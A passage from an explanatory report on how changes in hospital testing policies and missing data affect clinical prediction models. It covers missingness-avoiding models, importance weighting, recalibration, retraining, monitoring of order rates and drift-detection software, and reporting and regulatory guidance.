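The method's gains seem to depend more on the share of missing values in the test data than on the size of the shift, which is how Salvador and colleagues explain them. The method lost when the share rose from 10% in training to 30% in testing, but won easily when it rose from 30% to 50%, an equally large shift. The results also depended on why values were missing: the method did well when the test values were missing not at random, but lost on average when they were missing at random and the training values were missing under a different mechanism. The comparison did not include networks designed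 for incomplete data, such as NeuMISE, so it doesn't show which approach a hospital should prefer.

### Avoiding inputs that are often missing

A developer can also build a model that seldom needs a value the record lacks. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to minimise

prediction error + α × ρ

where ρ is the share of patients for whom the model has to use a missing value, and α sets the size of the penalty.

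In one example, a decision tree predicts cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree starts with the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, which requires an MRI scan that 77% of the patients did not have. The avoiding tree starts with a cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with a low score, all of whom had the scan. Its AUROC is slightly lower (0.73 instead of 0.74), but ρ falls from 77% to zero.

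The method also worked on real records with natural gaps. In a dementia dataset of 1,337 patients, the avoiding version of a random forest raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.780 and cut ρ from 66% to 3%. In a health survey, the AUROC of a linear model for high blood pressure fell from 0.851 to 0.845 as ρ fell from 100% to 0.4%. But the training and test data came from random splits, so the gaps had the same causes in both. Stempfle and colleagues warn that performance may fall if those causes change.

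In the example, the tree's predictions would stay the same if the clinic began to scan more patients with normal scores, because the tree never uses those scans. But if the clinic stopped scanning some patients with low scores, the tree would lack a value it uses to make their predictions. Avoiding a test that may be missing can also make a model much less useful when nothing else can replace the test. At Hospital A, where the only input is missing for 74% of patients, a model that avoided it would predict 12% for everyone. That would be right on average at both hospitals but useless for finding the severely ill.

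### Correcting a model from inputs alone

Once a new hospital shares its records, the developer can compare its inputs with the training data before any outcomes are known. The standard correction is importance weighting. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the weight of a training record with inputs x is

w(x) = (how common x is in the new setting) / (how common x is in the training data)

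The developer then refits the model to the weighted records. When A's model moves to B, a patient with a severe result gets a weight of 10/18 = 0.56, a patient with a reassuring result gets 40/8 = 5, and an untested patient gets 50/74 = 0.68. The fit then depends mostly on the kinds of patient that are common at B. This helps if the model is too simple to fit everyone well and the risk for each kind of record is the same in both places.

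Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The 80 patients with a reassuring result receive 40% of the total weight, so estimates from A's 1,000 weighted patients are about as precise as estimates from 418 unweighted ones. If a record at B had no counterpart at A, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

The more serious problem, described earlier, is that weighting leaves A's estimate for untested patients at 5.9%. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) excludes importance weighting from its experiments because a new relation can't be learned from records made under an old one. Its method estimates the new relation from the other variables in the new setting, but this requires a known causal diagram and normally distributed data. The experiments used simulations, a benchmark network and measurements of signalling in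 cells, not patients' records.

Knowing how a hospital chooses whom to test can be more useful than having more of its inputs. If the developer learns, perhaps from the laboratory manager, that B tests at random, the developer can infer from the tested patients that 20% of all patients are severely ill. The risk for untested patients is then 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% = 12%, which the developer can calculate without any outcomes from B. Without knowing how B chooses whom to test, the developer could conclude only that this risk is between 5% and 40%. The correction by Zhou and colleagues similarly depends on knowing that gaps are random.

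### Recalibrating and retraining once outcomes arrive

With outcomes from the new setting, the developer can estimate how risk has changed instead of assuming it. Recalibration is the smallest correction, but applying the same adjustment to everyone would make A's correct predictions for tested patients wrong. Adjusting only the predictions for untested patients avoids this. Adding 0.77 to the log-odds of their predicted risk, log(p / (1 − p)), raises it from 5.9% to 12%.

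Separate adjustments require enough patients in each group. In their work on conformal prediction, You and colleagues divide a group's error into two parts. The first comes from calibrating different groups together, and separate calibration removes it. The second comes from changes in the group's patients since calibration, and it remains. Separate calibration also adds uncertainty because it uses fewer patients for each group, so it helps only if the first part of the error is larger than the added uncertainty. With dozens of tests, a hospital can't calibrate every pattern separately and would have to choose the few tests that most affect its model.

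Retraining can correct more than recalibration can, including how a model ranks patients. In Pike's experiments, it restored the value of observation features on sparser records but made the models worse on complete ones. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) provides evidence from a real move between clinical datasets. The study first trained a network to reconstruct hidden values in one dataset, then used outcomes from a second dataset either to fit only a simple final layer or to retrain the whole network.

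| What the investigators fitted to the new outcomes | Outcome | Network with random starting weights | DuETT, an earlier pretrained model | New pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | Death | 0.498 | 0.709 | 0.731 |
| Final layer only | Acute kidney injury | 0.527 | 0.662 | 0.697 |
| Whole network | Death | 0.767 | 0.778 | 0.786 |
| Whole network | Acute kidney injury | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

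Pretraining with masks made a large difference to these AUROCs when the network stayed fixed. After full retraining, a network without pretraining came within 0.019 of the pretrained network's AUROC for death and 0.009 for kidney injury, so training on the new outcomes largely made up for the lack of pretraining. The datasets differed in more than how patients were tested, so these results don't isolate the effect of an observation shift.

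The main drawback of using outcomes is having to wait for them. Suppose Hospital A switches to B's policy, admits 100 patients a week and predicts death within 30 days. It would need about 150 untested patients with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting that their risk is 12% rather than 5.9%. Half of all patients are now untested, so this takes 300 admissions, or three weeks, and then another 30 days, for a total of about seven weeks. Checking average calibration in all patients would need roughly 670 admissions, more than twice as many. For a model that predicts heart disease over ten years, the testing policy could change several times before the outcomes were known.

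### What to monitor

The change in testing itself would show much sooner. A rise from 26% to 50% in the share of patients tested would probably be detectable after about 30 admissions, or two days. Hospitals can therefore track order rates, the time since the last test and the share of missing inputs as separate series, broken down by ward and time of day. If they track only the average measured value, they can't tell a change in patients from a change in who gets tested.

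Monitoring order rates alone can miss a change in observation, because a hospital can change whom it tests without changing how many patients it tests. The table shows what Hospital A would observe under two new policies.

| What the hospital tracks | Testing patients who look ill | Testing a random 50% | Testing a random 26% | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients tested | 26% | 50% | 26% | Same day |
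| Share of results showing severe illness | 69% | 20% | 20% | Same day |
| Risk among untested patients | 5.9% | 12% | 12% | After outcomes |
| Risk among all patients | 12% | 12% | 12% | After outcomes |

The share of abnormal results reveals both changes within days. It could also fall because healthier patients were arriving, so the hospital should compare it with something staff record for everyone, such as age or pulse on arrival. The overall outcome rate does not reveal either change. Checking calibration among tested and untested patients takes longest, but it shows directly whether the predictions are wrong.

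The time since the last test should be tracked separately because results can become out of date even when every patient has one. A sudden rise in missing values for one test code on every ward is more likely to be a software fault, as when new codes disrupted models in Boston in 2008.

A model's uncertainty estimate is a poor substitute for these checks. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) evaluates models that forecast how a patient's state will change. When the investigators hid half of the time points and filled the gaps with averages, one model's normalised error rose from 0.18 to 0.61. To estimate uncertainty, they repeated each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measured the variance. This variance should have risen with the error, but it fell from 0.030 to 0.014. Filling gaps with averages makes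 patients look more alike, which may explain why the predictions varied less.

Software can automate part of the monitoring. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe a free Python library that divides records into batches by date or hospital and compares them. Its main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q:

distance = √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

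Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all categories. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The library plots each batch as a point, with similar batches close together, so a sudden change appears as a jump and a seasonal pattern as a loop.

The library's results depend on the columns an analyst gives it. If a column records only whether a patient had the test, the distance is 0.21 when Hospital A switches to testing a random half of patients, but zero when it switches to testing a random 26%. If the column has three values (severe, not severe and not tested), the distance for the switch to 26% is 0.22.

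Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied the dashi software to notes from 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region. The plots showed an abrupt change at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and storage system, and another in March 2020, which they have not yet explained. The software identifies the date of a change, but staff still have to find out what happened. The other two case studies used simulated diabetes records with coding errors and a Mexican COVID-19 registry, so none of the three isolated a change in who gets tested.

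The library also trains new models on each batch and tests them on the other batches. This shows how well models transfer between periods, but not how the hospital's existing model is performing. After an abrupt change, Fernández-Narro and colleagues advise an urgent review, recalibration or retraining that favours recent patients, and limits on automated use until the model is safe again. They list new laboratory testing protocols as an example of covariate shift. A hospital that accepted this classification might wrongly rely on importance weighting.

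### Reporting and regulatory guidance

Current guidance covers measurement more fully than who gets measured. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, includes items on how and when investigators measured each input, how they handled missing data, and how users should deal with inputs that are unavailable or of poor quality. A report can satisfy these items without stating how often staff repeated a test or who decided to order it. Another hospital would need those details to judge whether a missing result means the same thing there.

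Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for appraising the quality of prediction model studies, to judge whether the investigators defined and assessed the inputs similarly for all participants, and whether the inputs would be available when clinicians use the model. A lactate test could seem to meet the first requirement when one laboratory analysed every sample by the same method, even if doctors took samples only from patients who looked ill. Reviewers would have to ask about test ordering separately.

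The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates some prediction models as medical devices, finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans* in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan could include recalibration at individual hospitals, with separate checks for tested and untested patients. But it does not cover changes to a hospital's testing policy, so unless the hospital has agreed to report them, the manufacturer may learn that routine morning blood tests have ended only when the model's predictions start to fail.
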